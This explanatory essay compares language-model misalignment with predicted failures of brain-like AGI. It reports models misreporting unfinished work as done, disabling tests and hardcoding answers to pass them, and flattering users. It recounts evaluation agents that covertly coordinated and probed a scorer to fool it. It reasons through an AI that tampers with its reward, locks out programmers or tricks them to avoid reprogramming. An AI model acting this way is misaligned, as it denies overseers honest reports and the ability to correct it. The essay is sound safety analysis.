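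The way a language model generalizes looks more human when compared with how people judge others. Someone who learned that a colleague had been secretly planting security holes for months would expect other bad behaviour from that colleague, and wouldn't trust them with money. A language model extends "bad" from code to unrelated subjects, such as husbands, much as a person judging somebody else might, but it then acts as if the judgement were about itself.

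What an act means to the model therefore greatly affects how training on it carries over to new situations. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that a model which learned to cheat on its training tasks became misaligned in other ways. The effect disappeared when they trained on documents written to break the conceptual link between this cheating and bad behaviour. Similarly, a person who bluffs at poker doesn't start lying to friends.

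Other results are harder to see as human-like. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a prompt described the user as bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers until the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, which raised GPT-4o's rate to 22.3%. Even the educational examples, which had not caused misalignment in the original tests, made GPT-4.1 misaligned when the questions resembled the training prompts.

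The models' descriptions of themselves are also odd. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and asked each resulting model whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one:

| Training data | Picked the misaligned AI | Questions with a harmful answer in ten tries |
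|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, sports or medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Bad security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Bad legal advice | 0% | 92% |

Plenty of people do harm while thinking well of themselves, so the pattern in the lower rows isn't alien. But it is strange that training a model on bad medical advice rather than bad legal advice should change whether it describes itself as good.

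It is also unclear whether these models are only playing a role. Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress suggests that a model can play a villain without changing underneath. Consistent with this, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that fine-tuning models to play a character hardly changed their internal representations of what is true. In emergently misaligned models, however, these representations changed broadly, well beyond the subject of the training. This weakens the hope that the decent assistant is still intact beneath the role, though a change in what a model represents as true is not the same as a change in its goals.

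### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. One well-known type asks the model to play an assistant with no rules, often called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". The villain feature that Wang and colleagues found activates strongly on jailbreaks of this type, and the misaligned reasoning models sometimes mentioned DAN. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Su and colleagues trace emergent misalignment and susceptibility to jailbreaks to overlapping representations of character.

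Emergently misaligned models still differ from jailbroken ones in that they can respond maliciously even when the request is harmless. Betley's team compared their models, which were trained on insecure code, with jailbroken models that had been fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. Quanta Magazine reports that the models trained on insecure code were much more likely to give a malicious answer to an innocent question, such as "What's your wish?"

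People can also be talked into things by flattery or apparent authority. But an actor who agrees to play a bomb-maker doesn't give the audience a working recipe, and a person's decency doesn't depend on a stray word at the end of a question. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of eight questions for emergently misaligned models. The evilness scores for different versions of the same question varied by an average of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. The models' concept of cruelty is as accurate as before, so a failure like this concerns whether, and how reliably, that concept influences their behavior.

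### Whether alien motives have to be catastrophic

Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI will have somewhat alien motives, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue. But in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* and in talks based on it, he disputes their conclusion that such motives would lead to catastrophe.

Carlsmith thinks the argument restates an older one, which held that an AI whose values were even slightly wrong would push them to an extreme at which almost nothing of value was left. He accepts this for an AI that rules the universe and optimises as hard as it can. But few people would trust a human in that position either, so the problem can't be that the AI isn't human. Developers are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions safely, and an assistant could do that even with quite peculiar motives.

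On Carlsmith's account, calling an AI alien means that it will behave strangely on some unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier, for example, can mistake a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus and still sort ordinary photographs well, including many unlike its training data. For strange behavior to cause a disaster, the AI has to seek power on the inputs where it could do great harm. Carlsmith also noted in December 2025 that nobody had yet seen a model reason that it was an alien, that humans wanted a different world, and that it should therefore take over. The attack on Hugging Face the following July does little to change this, since those agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how their test was scored.

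He is right logically, but the experiments on emergent misalignment are less reassuring about where the strange inputs will occur. Misbehaviour triggered by code matters much more than misbehaviour on fishing trips, because AI agents spend much of their time writing code. In Anthropic's cheating experiment, ordinary alignment training made the model behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent, which is where good behaviour matters most.

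A questioner at one of Carlsmith's talks argued that two people may agree about nearly everything they meet in daily life but disagree badly about the strangest options either could think of, and that a powerful planner searches for strange options. Carlsmith answered that good behaviour needn't be a goal the AI maximises. An honest person refuses to tell a particular lie, rather than trying to minimise the number of lies in the world or even the number they will tell in their lifetime. Someone whose idea of honesty differed slightly from ours might be safe to live with, provided they used it to reject actions in this way.

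This helps only up to a point. The household AGI found the drug once it considered enough plans, and a rule that rejects actions can fail in the same way. If an AI's sense of honesty wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, a planner that considers 100,000 harmful actions will find about ten that pass. Carlsmith grants that this is a problem for an AI pursuing long-term results, and isn't sure how hard it would be to block enough of the ways around its prohibitions.

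Getting learned values to carry over to new situations would probably be harder with a brain-like AGI than with a language model. A language model can pick up a flat refusal to lie from people who have one. A brain-like AGI would have to learn to rate lying low, and its planner would keep searching for lies that it had rated too highly. A questioner asked Carlsmith to imagine a company that discovers a brain-inspired design mid-race and has two months to put it in charge of research. He agreed that a new paradigm was "a great reason to be worried" that safety work on the old one would no longer apply.

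## Whether good behaviour survives continual learning

A company that sells a language model usually tests one set of weights and then serves those same weights, so the test results still apply months later. A brain-like AGI would keep changing what it knows and wants for as long as it ran, so even thorough test results could be out of date within a few months.

Language models may soon raise the same problem. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many alignment methods, including RLHF, assume a single model that stays the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant, CodeBot. Under current practice, its developers would train, freeze, evaluate and then release it. If CodeBot learned while it served users, there would be no finished version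 to evaluate.

Small changes can add up even if no single change is noticeable. Suppose CodeBot complies with one in 1,000 dangerous requests, and each night's learning raises the odds by 5%. The next day's rate is 0.105%, which no ordinary test could distinguish from 0.1%. After 100 nights the rate is 12%, and after 200 it is 95%.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a way to limit such drift, which is to train the model at each update to minimise

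L = L_pref + λR − γM

L_pref measures how badly the model meets people's current preferences, R measures how far it has moved from earlier, approved versions, and M is an optional term for remembering past preferences. λ and γ set the strength of R and M. R's effect depends heavily on which earlier version is used for comparison. A 5% change would look small compared with yesterday's CodeBot, but a comparison with the original would show the gap widening every night. Developers can't simply keep CodeBot close to the original, though, because laws change and people discover failures that the first round of training missed.

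*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests several causes of drift. Developers carefully choose their training data, but a deployed agent learns from whatever its job rewards. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and an agent in a similar job might too. An agent might also notice that two of its goals conflict, decide which matters more, and save that conclusion, whereas an older model would have lost it when the chat ended. Agents that share a memory could then spread the new priority. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found that only Anthropic, in its risk report on Claude Mythos, had explicitly discussed misalignment spreading in this way.

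### Why new ideas test old values

Byrnes thinks the greatest danger comes from an AI that can make open-ended discoveries. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he argues that such progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ones can build on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data.

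The mathematicians can do this because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, an ability Byrnes calls discernment. An AI would also need discernment in areas where no program can check its answers, such as running a business or moral philosophy.

Byrnes wrote this before the mathematics results of 2026, when he thought that public language models hardly accumulated the ideas they selected. Scientists leave a refuted idea out of the next textbook, but a model that corrected its own mistake would lose the correction when the conversation ended. The Navier–Stokes agents accumulated more, because they built on each other's partial results for days, though Lean and OpenAI's staff helped with the selection.

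Each idea an AGI accumulates gives it options its training never covered. Soares used the term "sharp left turn" in 2022 for the point at which an AI's abilities carry over to many new fields and its alignment does not. The argument for this asymmetry is that failed experiments and collapsed bridges help correct false beliefs in every field, but nothing similar corrects bad values. For example, if the household AGI drugs its owner's tea, the drug works whether or not using it was right.

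Byrnes illustrates the problem with a demigod called Ev, who designed humans 100,000 years ago. She wanted them to leave many descendants, so she gave them a taste for sugar and an urge to explore, which worked well in Africa at the time. When she returns in 2025, people are drinking Coca-Cola and exploring video game worlds. The drives still work as she designed them, but people have invented new ways to satisfy them. Ev is a better model for AGI programmers than evolution is, because she designs the drives herself, but programmers would not leave their creation alone for 100,000 years. Byrnes agrees that supervision makes a big difference, but doubts that people could keep up with an AGI that was generating, selecting and accumulating ideas on its own.

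Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that humanity's sudden rise had causes specific to evolution. As Byrnes summarises the argument, other animals pass on very little of what they learn, and humans leapt ahead once they could pass on a lot. Language models already learn from human culture, so Pope expects no second leap of this kind. Byrnes replies that Pope explains how ideas spread but leaves out selection and accumulation. Byrnes's reply is a good reason to think a further leap is possible, but not that it would be sudden. He expects the transition to take perhaps a couple of years.

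Pope and Millidge also argue that alignment should carry over further than ability, because people usually know what they want before they know how to get it. For example, Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he is certainly against making one. An AI that had learned his preferences would therefore have guidance about a technology that neither of them could yet build. The argument is persuasive for plagues but less so for inventions that people have no settled opinion about, and it assumes that the AI continues to care about people's opinions.

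One commenter found the gradual pace of progress reassuring because, if each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on one should work on the next, and developers can fix problems as they appear. Byrnes answered that people today make nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains as the people who made stone tools. An AGI could change as much without any new release for developers to test.

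### What a sealed box would select for

Byrnes's sealed box, in which millions of AIs must build new sciences over thousands of simulated years, is a test of all three ingredients. He argues that the AIs couldn't just keep whatever seemed right to them, because errors would compound. Suppose they wrongly accept 1% of new results, and each result depends on the one before. The chance that a whole chain is sound falls quickly:

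| Length of chain | 1% of results wrong | 0.1% of results wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 results | 37% | 90% |
| 500 results | 0.7% | 61% |

The AIs would therefore need a reliable standard for what to keep. In the comments on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says that any such standard amounts to an objective, so he expects goal-directed selection to replace the influence of human text.

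The argument that a standard is needed is convincing, but whether the standard leads to ruthlessness depends on what it applies to. If the box keeps a theorem whenever Lean accepts the proof, betraying colleagues doesn't help an AI get its theorem accepted. But AIs that run a civilisation also have to divide up computing power and decide whose reports to trust. If the box keeps every strategy that wins a research group more computing power, it will keep strategies for misleading other groups. Byrnes means both kinds of selection, since he wants the box to select plans and strategies as well as knowledge. Goal-directed selection therefore favours ruthlessness when it covers how the AIs treat each other and counts only the results.

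Humanity went through its own version of the box without becoming ruthless, which Byrnes would credit to the social drives that each generation is born with. A language model that learned good behaviour only from pretraining would have nothing comparable to renew it, which is why the proposal to keep repeating character training matters. A brain-like AGI's reward function would still apply after a thousand years of new ideas, which would be an advantage if the reward function were right to begin with.

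The commenter who proposed continuing character training also suggested that an AI could check each update against its existing character before accepting it. This would catch abrupt changes but would be less useful against slow drift like CodeBot's, because the character it checks against would be drifting too.

Values that never changed might not be desirable anyway. People are mostly content to leave the future to their children without knowing what the children will come to want. Byrnes suggests that developers could treat AGIs similarly, by giving them social and moral drives that people approve of and accepting whatever the AGIs concluded. He calls this a "cop-out option", and it again depends on getting the drives right.

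### Whether notes and long memories are enough

Critics have raised several objections to Byrnes's argument, illustrated with the game Breakout, that a frozen network can't imitate a long learning process. Some expect that a big enough context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, would let a frozen network do this. Byrnes replies that no context window could turn GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, into GPT-5.

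A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* wondered whether clever adults who forgot everything after an hour could still invent things by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes imagines such people trying to invent linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. Each works for an hour and leaves notes for the next. He thinks they would fail however good the notes were, because learning the ideas well enough to add to them takes far longer than an hour.

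Byrnes makes the same prediction about a language model whose training text contained no linear algebra and which is then given textbooks on the subject in its context window. The model's weights don't change, so each time it produces a token, it has to work out the material again in a limited number of steps. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, so Byrnes thinks the model would run out of steps.

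One of the critics who hoped notes would work replied that the model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and use that when it reached eigenvectors. Byrnes thinks such notes would be just another textbook. The critic agreed that current models would probably fail the test, but argued that AI could automate much of AI research without inventing anything as new as linear algebra. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it, and running it would resolve more of the disagreement than further argument.

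Other critics pointed to experiments in which a frozen network, trained on records of another agent learning, seemed to have learned how to learn. Byrnes objected that the network might only have copied the other agent's best strategies. The critic who had cited one such result rechecked its graph and agreed that it didn't show the network outperforming the agent it was trained on, though he still had some hope for another part of the work.

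Fine-tuning avoids Byrnes's objection because it changes the weights. He accepts that continually updating a model on its own experience would be real continual learning, but doubts that a language model could teach itself new concepts this way. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* is more hopeful. Researchers used to worry mainly about catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task destroys an old skill, but large pretrained models forget much less than small ones. Their main weakness now is that they are poor at using what they have learned to learn the next thing faster. The essay leaves open whether models could overcome this by writing notes, retrieving them when needed and training on them, or whether something more fundamental is missing.

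The answer also matters for safety. If notes are enough, people can read what an agent has learned and delete the worrying parts, although *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent whose learning is all in text files could copy itself more easily. If learning requires constant changes to the weights, language models will lose much of the safety advantage of having frozen weights. So if the critics who expect fine-tuning to work are right, language models will be more capable but harder to keep aligned.

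### What the tests of 2026 found

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports that by November 2026 researchers had built tests of whether agents learn from earlier tasks in areas including software, strategic games and epidemiological forecasting. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which more than 50 experts helped write, an agent works through five levels of a professional assignment and must pass each to reach the next. The best of 17 setups passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 23.3% of the assignments. Letting agents revise their work after feedback raised completion by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

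*Learning on the Job* (2026) kept the weights of the model Mistral Large frozen and gave it a memory, which held lessons either from its own experience or from instruction:

| Memory | Success on a single try | Solved, of 84 tasks the model failed without memory | Solutions it could still reproduce later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 0 | – |
| Own experience | 10.3% | 5 | 88% |
| Instruction | about 17% | 22 | 65% |

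Memory clearly helped, though even the best result was below the roughly 25% that leading models score on the same test. The model learned more from instruction, but the last column shows that it was less likely to retain what it learned that way. This is a concern for alignment because people would probably correct an agent's conduct by instructing it.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) provides direct evidence that safe behaviour can wear away. It reports that training a model on its own output can weaken its safety training, and that agents can become less safe as they accumulate memories. A remedy for the memory problem did not fully restore their original safety. The agents also turned outside software projects into tools for themselves without checking whether the software was dangerous. Gemini-2.5-Flash refused only 2.7% of the unsafe projects at first, and 68.5% after the researchers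 added one sentence telling it to assess safety before going ahead.

*SEABench* (2026) criticises that work for relying on short tasks and existing safety tests, which miss dangers that develop slowly. It proposes following agents for longer as they rewrite their own memories and skills, and working out which failures those changes caused. The evidence so far shows that learning can erode good behaviour, but gives little idea of how far the erosion would go over years of work.

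### Correction by continuing reward

Continual learning can also repair an AI's values, except after acts that nobody can undo. Suppose the coffee robot rates taking a colleague's cup at 9, the colleague presses the complaint button, and the robot loses 20 points. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new rating is 9 + 0.5 × [−20 − 9] = −5.5, so one complaint is enough to deter the robot. A robot with the same mistaken rating but no continual learning would take a cup every morning until its developers retrained it.

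Colleagues' complaints can correct the robot only for the thefts they notice. If stealing a cup saved the robot a step and colleagues seldom noticed, the robot could learn to steal even if it had started out honest, much as the accounting AGI learned to tell the lies its auditor missed. Continual learning from reward moves an agent's wants towards whatever the reward function actually reinforces, so it improves a badly trained agent only when the reward function is better than the agent's existing values.

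Language models that learn continually could benefit from quick correction too. When an agent misbehaves in a situation its developers had not foreseen, they could retrain it at once instead of adding another line to its instructions. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists this as a possible benefit, but cautions that methods that teach an agent new skills well may not be as good at teaching it better values. A reader commented that the agent might also tamper with its own reward, and the authors agreed that continual learning makes this more likely.

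## Which failures each kind of AI makes more or less likely

If training moves an AI towards whatever its reward actually reinforces, different rewards should produce different kinds of misbehaviour. In August 2026, Byrnes argued that this is already happening in language models, which developers train on four kinds of signal. According to Byrnes, imitating people brings in human vices, human approval produces flattery, automatic checkers produce ruthless pursuit of the literal goal, and approval from another language model produces trickery. As a rule of thumb, Byrnes expects more training on a signal to produce more of the corresponding failure.

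The scheme covers only behaviour, not whether a hidden motive lies behind it. It helps the comparison because a brain-like AGI would lack the first signal and depend heavily on rewards like the other three.

### Human vices

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, picked fights with users, acted jealous and spiteful, and tried to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Byrnes says that Sydney was trained purely by imitation, with no RL, so he attributes its behaviour to the vices in human text, as he does with emergent misalignment.

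One commenter objected that imitation of human text explains the type of misbehaviour but not why Sydney was so much worse than other models of its time. Those models had also learned from human text, so something particular to Sydney must have made the difference, perhaps its fine-tuning examples or its instructions. Knowing that a chatbot imitates human text is therefore not enough to predict whether it will act like a jealous lover.

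### Flattery

OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious for telling users what they wanted to hear, and in April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made this worse. Lecture slides from UC San Diego compare the cause to how Instagram and TikTok recommend content that people have liked.

RLHF can turn a slight preference for flattery into a strong habit. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its replies, and raters prefer a flattering reply to a plain one 60% of the time. A standard reward model converts this preference into a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4). With β = 0.1, the ratio formula for RLHF multiplies the odds of flattery by

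exp(log(1.5)/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

The odds of a flattering reply rise from 1:9 to about 6.4:1, so the model now flatters in about 86% of its replies, although the raters only slightly preferred flattery.

Another commenter pointed out that raters judge warmth, honesty, safety and tone with a single choice, so someone who picks the kinder of two replies may unintentionally reward its flattery. Byrnes worries most about questions so hard that people can't judge the answers, where a flattering model could mislead them about something important.

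### Literal-minded ruthlessness

Byrnes cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as an example of what automatic checkers can produce. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

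OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability with a set of tasks. An estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve by the required method. The agents behind the attack were supposed to be isolated from each other but had found a way to exchange messages. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by the wrong method. They searched Hugging Face for details of how the scorer worked, hoping to fool it. They were wrong about the scorer and could have received full marks by submitting the answers.

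GPT-5.6 Sol analyzed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The investigators had little time to check these figures, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack.

The agents generally knew that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one. This looks a lot like Byrnes's genie, but two details fit that comparison less well.

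First, agents took risks for each other. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing so that the others could learn from the result. Many of these agents thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose, and OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain settings. Even so, wanting a high score for themselves doesn't explain why they helped the others.

Second, moral objections occasionally worked. When one agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea, calling it manipulation of a real person, and the first agent obeyed.

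The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, so Byrnes is inferring that automatic checkers were to blame. A commenter argued that the message board also mattered because it worked as a shared memory, turning many agents' short-term goal of finishing a task into a lasting common project. If so, the same training might have done much less harm had the agents been kept isolated.

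### Misleading claims of success

Byrnes's discussion of trickery relies on Greenblatt's April 2026 Redwood Research report, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt had been using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on long, difficult projects, and found that the models often left work unfinished, reported it as done, and played down the problems.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no.

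He tried to stop the models from quitting early by requiring them to write a sentence saying they had thoroughly completed the task. They sometimes wrote it when it was false. Using other AIs as reviewers helped, but a confident write-up could fool them, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

Greenblatt calls this seeking apparent success. He attributes it to training with RL on tasks that are hard to grade, and thinks it comes from a mix of habits and self-deception rather than a deliberate plan. He says his way of working makes such problems more common than in ordinary use. In April he gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, but thought it very likely that similar ones would persist where even experts struggle to check the result.

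His report is good evidence of the behaviour but weaker evidence that AI judges cause it, because a hurried human grader could also reward a tidy, completed checklist.

### How separate the failures are

One reader thought flattery, ruthlessness and trickery were all the same failure, in which a model exploits whatever is grading it. Byrnes accepts that the categories overlap, but he thinks the best way to get a good grade from a person differs from the best way to get one from a language model. It is more useful to distinguish a judge from a checking program. The model being trained has to mislead a language model judge, which can roughly infer the intention behind an instruction, but it can openly ignore that intention when the grader is a program that can't detect it.

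A model trained on several signals may also behave differently depending on which signal it thinks is being used. OpenAI found that during RL for capabilities, o3 and some newer models increasingly reasoned about how a task was graded or supervised. The increase appeared in games as well as in tests of alignment and ability. Byrnes expects such models to be ruthless when they suspect an automatic checker is grading them and deceptive when they suspect an AI judge is.

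This could explain why users disagree so much about how often models cheat, but differences in supervision might explain it just as well. One user described leaving a model to work until a few hundred software tests passed. Hours later it reported success, having disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and written the expected answers for 10 others directly into the program. The same user saw little misbehaviour when giving frequent instructions. Tasks with automatic checkers also tend to run for a long time unsupervised, so we can't use everyday experience to separate the two explanations.

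### How a brain-like AGI would compare

Everything about brain-like AGI here is a prediction.

A brain-like AGI would probably be less prone than a language model to misbehave as Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, did. It would learn what jealous lovers say by reading about them, but it would need its own motive to say the same things. It might pretend to be jealous if this kept a user talking. It might also become jealous if its programmers gave it humanlike social drives, hoping to make it kind, because wanting a person's approval could make it resent that person's other friends.

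Flattery depends more on the reward. Suppose the programmers press a reward button whenever the AGI does what they want. *The technical alignment problem* warns that the AGI might torture people unless they press the button. Flattery would be the mildest of the methods its planner could find for getting the button pressed. Even without a reward for approval, an AGI that needed people's help would have a reason to flatter them.

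Literal-minded ruthlessness is the failure Byrnes most expects to get worse. Designers want an AGI that finds solutions they would never have thought of, and he sees no principled difference between such a solution and a loophole. He tells the story of a Soviet shoe factory that received a bonus for each shoe it made from a limited supply of leather, so it made huge numbers of tiny children's shoes. A reward function that counts shoes would reward this in the same way as good management.

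Of existing AI failures, those of checker-trained language models are therefore the most similar to the ones predicted for brain-like AGI. In both cases, a reward that depends only on results reinforces any behavior that achieves them. But the Hugging Face agents had also learned from human text, which is probably the source of the objection to the email. A brain-like AGI without social drives would object only if it expected the email to cause trouble. A brain-like AGI of similar ability may therefore be more ruthless than the attack suggests.

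Deception should also be worse in brain-like AGI, because a behaviorist reward function rewards every lie that goes unnoticed. Opus 4.5 misled Greenblatt in its summary but admitted the truth when he asked. A brain-like AGI that had planned its deception would expect the question and have an answer ready.

### Failures that belong mainly to brain-like AGI

An AI can exploit a poor measurement, or it can interfere with the measuring. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) calls such interference "wireheading". The coffee robot exploits a poor measurement when it puts a stone on the desk sensor, because the sensor still measures weight correctly. Changing the number the sensor reports would be wireheading.

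Byrnes argues that wireheading, in which an AGI tampers with its own reward signal, is dangerous because the AGI has a reason to stop its programmers from interfering before it starts. Suppose tampering earns 1,000 points a day and the programmers would repair the fault after one day. The AGI would earn 1,000 points if it left them alone, but 365,000 if it first locked them out for a year. It would act on this only if it had come to want reward for its own sake, which Byrnes thinks is possible but not inevitable. Most people, for comparison, like feeling good but also care about other things.

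Language models can also tamper with their scores, as the Hugging Face agents tried to do. But this is mainly a problem for brain-like AGI, because developers normally stop giving a language model rewards when they release it. A brain-like AGI's reward function would keep working for as long as the AGI ran, so the AGI would always have a reason to tamper with it.

A brain-like AGI might also resist correction. Byrnes imagines one that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop:

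1. It considers letting her reprogram it.
2. It predicts that it would then stop working on cancer, which makes a cure less likely, so its value function rates the plan badly.
3. It considers tricking her into leaving it alone.
4. It predicts that a cure is now more likely, so it prefers this plan.

The same reasoning works for almost any goal about the future, which is why researchers call it instrumental convergence. A language model that pursued long-term goals could also plan this way, but one that mostly imitates people is less likely to.

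Another problem could come from drives that programmers add to help the AGI learn. It might need a reward for curiosity to explore enough to become capable. It could then keep seeking novelty for its own sake when its owners want it to do something dull.

### Failures that belong mainly to language models

A language model learns many characters, and a change of prompt or a little fine-tuning can change which one it resembles. A brain-like AGI would have one value function and use it in every conversation. Its priorities could still shift with its drives, as a nauseous person loses interest in cake, and it could pretend to be somebody else. But it would have no collection of other people's characters that it could switch to by accident.

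Language models can also keep habits that no longer earn reward. One critic of the idea that models constantly seek reward thinks many of their faults are such habits. Greenblatt's experience is consistent with this. Opus 4.5 kept inventing time limits as an excuse to stop, even though he had told it to be thorough. If stopping early had earned reward in training, a model with frozen weights would keep doing it regardless of what its users thought. A brain-like AGI would continue to receive rewards, which could train the habit out.

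### The comparison

| Failure | Language models | Brain-like AGI (prediction) | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human vices | Yes | Less | Language models copy behaviour from text; a brain-like AGI would need its own motive | Clear cases in language models, though Sydney's severity is unexplained |
| Flattery | Yes | More extreme if approval earns reward, otherwise a tactic | A planner can consider every way of getting approval | Strong for language models; theory for the rest |
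| Literal-minded ruthlessness | Yes, especially on automatically checked tasks | More | Search exploits whatever the reward leaves out, with no imitated habits to restrain it | Strong that it happens; moderate that checkers cause it; older game-playing AIs support the prediction |
| Trickery | Yes, especially on work that is hard to check | More, and better hidden | Unnoticed lies earn reward | Detailed reports from users; the cause is uncertain |
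| Tampering with its own reward | Sometimes, mostly when being graded | More | Its reward function keeps running | Attempts by language models; theory for the rest |
| Resisting correction | Less while imitation dominates | More | Being changed interferes with most long-term goals | Mostly theory |
| Unwanted curiosity | Little | More | Programmers may need to reward exploration | Theory |
| Switching characters | Yes | Little, except as pretence | Only language models learn by copying many people | Strong for language models; theory for the rest |
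| Leftover habits | Yes | Less | Continual learning removes habits that stop paying | Suggestive reports from users; theory for the rest |

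## Which language-model safety methods would carry over to brain-like AGI

Most methods that keep language models well behaved start from a pretrained model that already imitates people fairly well. A brain-like AGI would not start from such a model, so those methods would have little effect on it. Methods that only require developers to inspect or confine a system should carry over better.

### Choosing the training text

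Developers can remove nasty or dangerous material from a language model's training text, or add documents in which an AI behaves well. This changes the model's behaviour directly, because the model writes what it has learned to predict. In July 2026 Anthropic published a related method, which confines knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses to particular modules of a language model that developers can then switch off.

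Filtering virology papers out of a brain-like AGI's training data would leave it knowing less virology, because it would learn from text too. But the gap might not last, since the AGI would keep reading and experimenting after training, and its purpose would be to work out things nobody had told it. Filtering also wouldn't shape its motives, because those wouldn't come from text.

Choosing a brain-like AGI's early experiences would be the nearest equivalent to choosing a language model's training text. Programmers could decide which tasks it practised and which people it met. This would affect which habits earned reward first, but even careful choices couldn't make up for a reward function that favoured the wrong things.

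### Human approval as a reward

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes has an imaginary language-model researcher suggest that, since nobody knows what reward function to give a brain-like AGI, we could borrow from RLHF and use a classifier trained on examples of good and bad behaviour.

Byrnes argues that RLHF only puts "a gentle thumb on the scale", making some of the pretrained model's existing behaviour more common. A brain-like AGI would start by moving at random and would have to learn everything it did from reward.

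RLHF's penalty for drifting from the pretrained model would carry over poorly, because a brain-like AGI would start from random behaviour. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, with one right choice out of ten at each step. A random agent would complete it with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so an agent that always completes it has a KL divergence from random behaviour of log(10¹⁰⁰⁰), or about 2,303. A pretrained model that already succeeds once in 100 tries needs a divergence of only log(100), or about 4.6. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.5, the penalty is about 2.3 for the language model, which would barely restrain it, and about 1,151 for the brain-like AGI, which would stop it from learning the task at all.

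The AGI would therefore have to optimise hard against the classifier, without a meaningful penalty. Byrnes expects it to find unfamiliar situations where the classifier gives high scores to things people would hate. The classifier would also reward undetected lies, like those of the accounting AGI.

The researcher replies that language models already exploit their reward models when the optimisation is too strong, and that this is harmless because the model just starts printing "bean bean bean" and becomes less capable. Developers are glad to add the penalty that prevents this, since it makes the model more useful as well as safer. The researcher asks why a brain-like AGI would become dangerous instead of useless.

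Byrnes argues that today's RL algorithms are weak outside certain settings, such as chess. Brains use RL to carry out long, untried plans, such as a Moon landing or a palace coup, and sometimes succeed the first time. An AGI that learned as well as a brain, but from a faulty reward, would competently pursue a strange goal.

Events since 2025 have weakened the researcher's reply. The agents that attacked Hugging Face hacked skillfully in an attempt to fool a scorer. The attack shows that an AI can try to exploit its grader without becoming incompetent, though it doesn't show what RL could build from nothing, because the agents started as pretrained models.

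Programmers might try to fix the proposal by letting RL make the AGI competent first, saving a copy, and then penalising drift from that copy. The penalty could then be gentle, but the copy's motives would have come from the earlier rewards, and the penalty would preserve them whether they were good or bad. The penalty is useful in RLHF because pretraining has already produced mostly decent behaviour to preserve. A hybrid built around a language model could keep some of that benefit.

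Byrnes would replace the classifier with a reward function that is mostly readable code and responds to the AGI's thoughts. His objection to the classifier is persuasive when applied to an AGI that learns everything from reward, but he has no working alternative yet.

### Constitutions and character training

A constitution is a document that developers use in training to describe how a model should behave. Byrnes thinks constitutional training, like RLHF, mainly favours some patterns from pretraining over others, and character training presumably does the same. The blog post *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) gives its author's impression that more capable models follow such documents better, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

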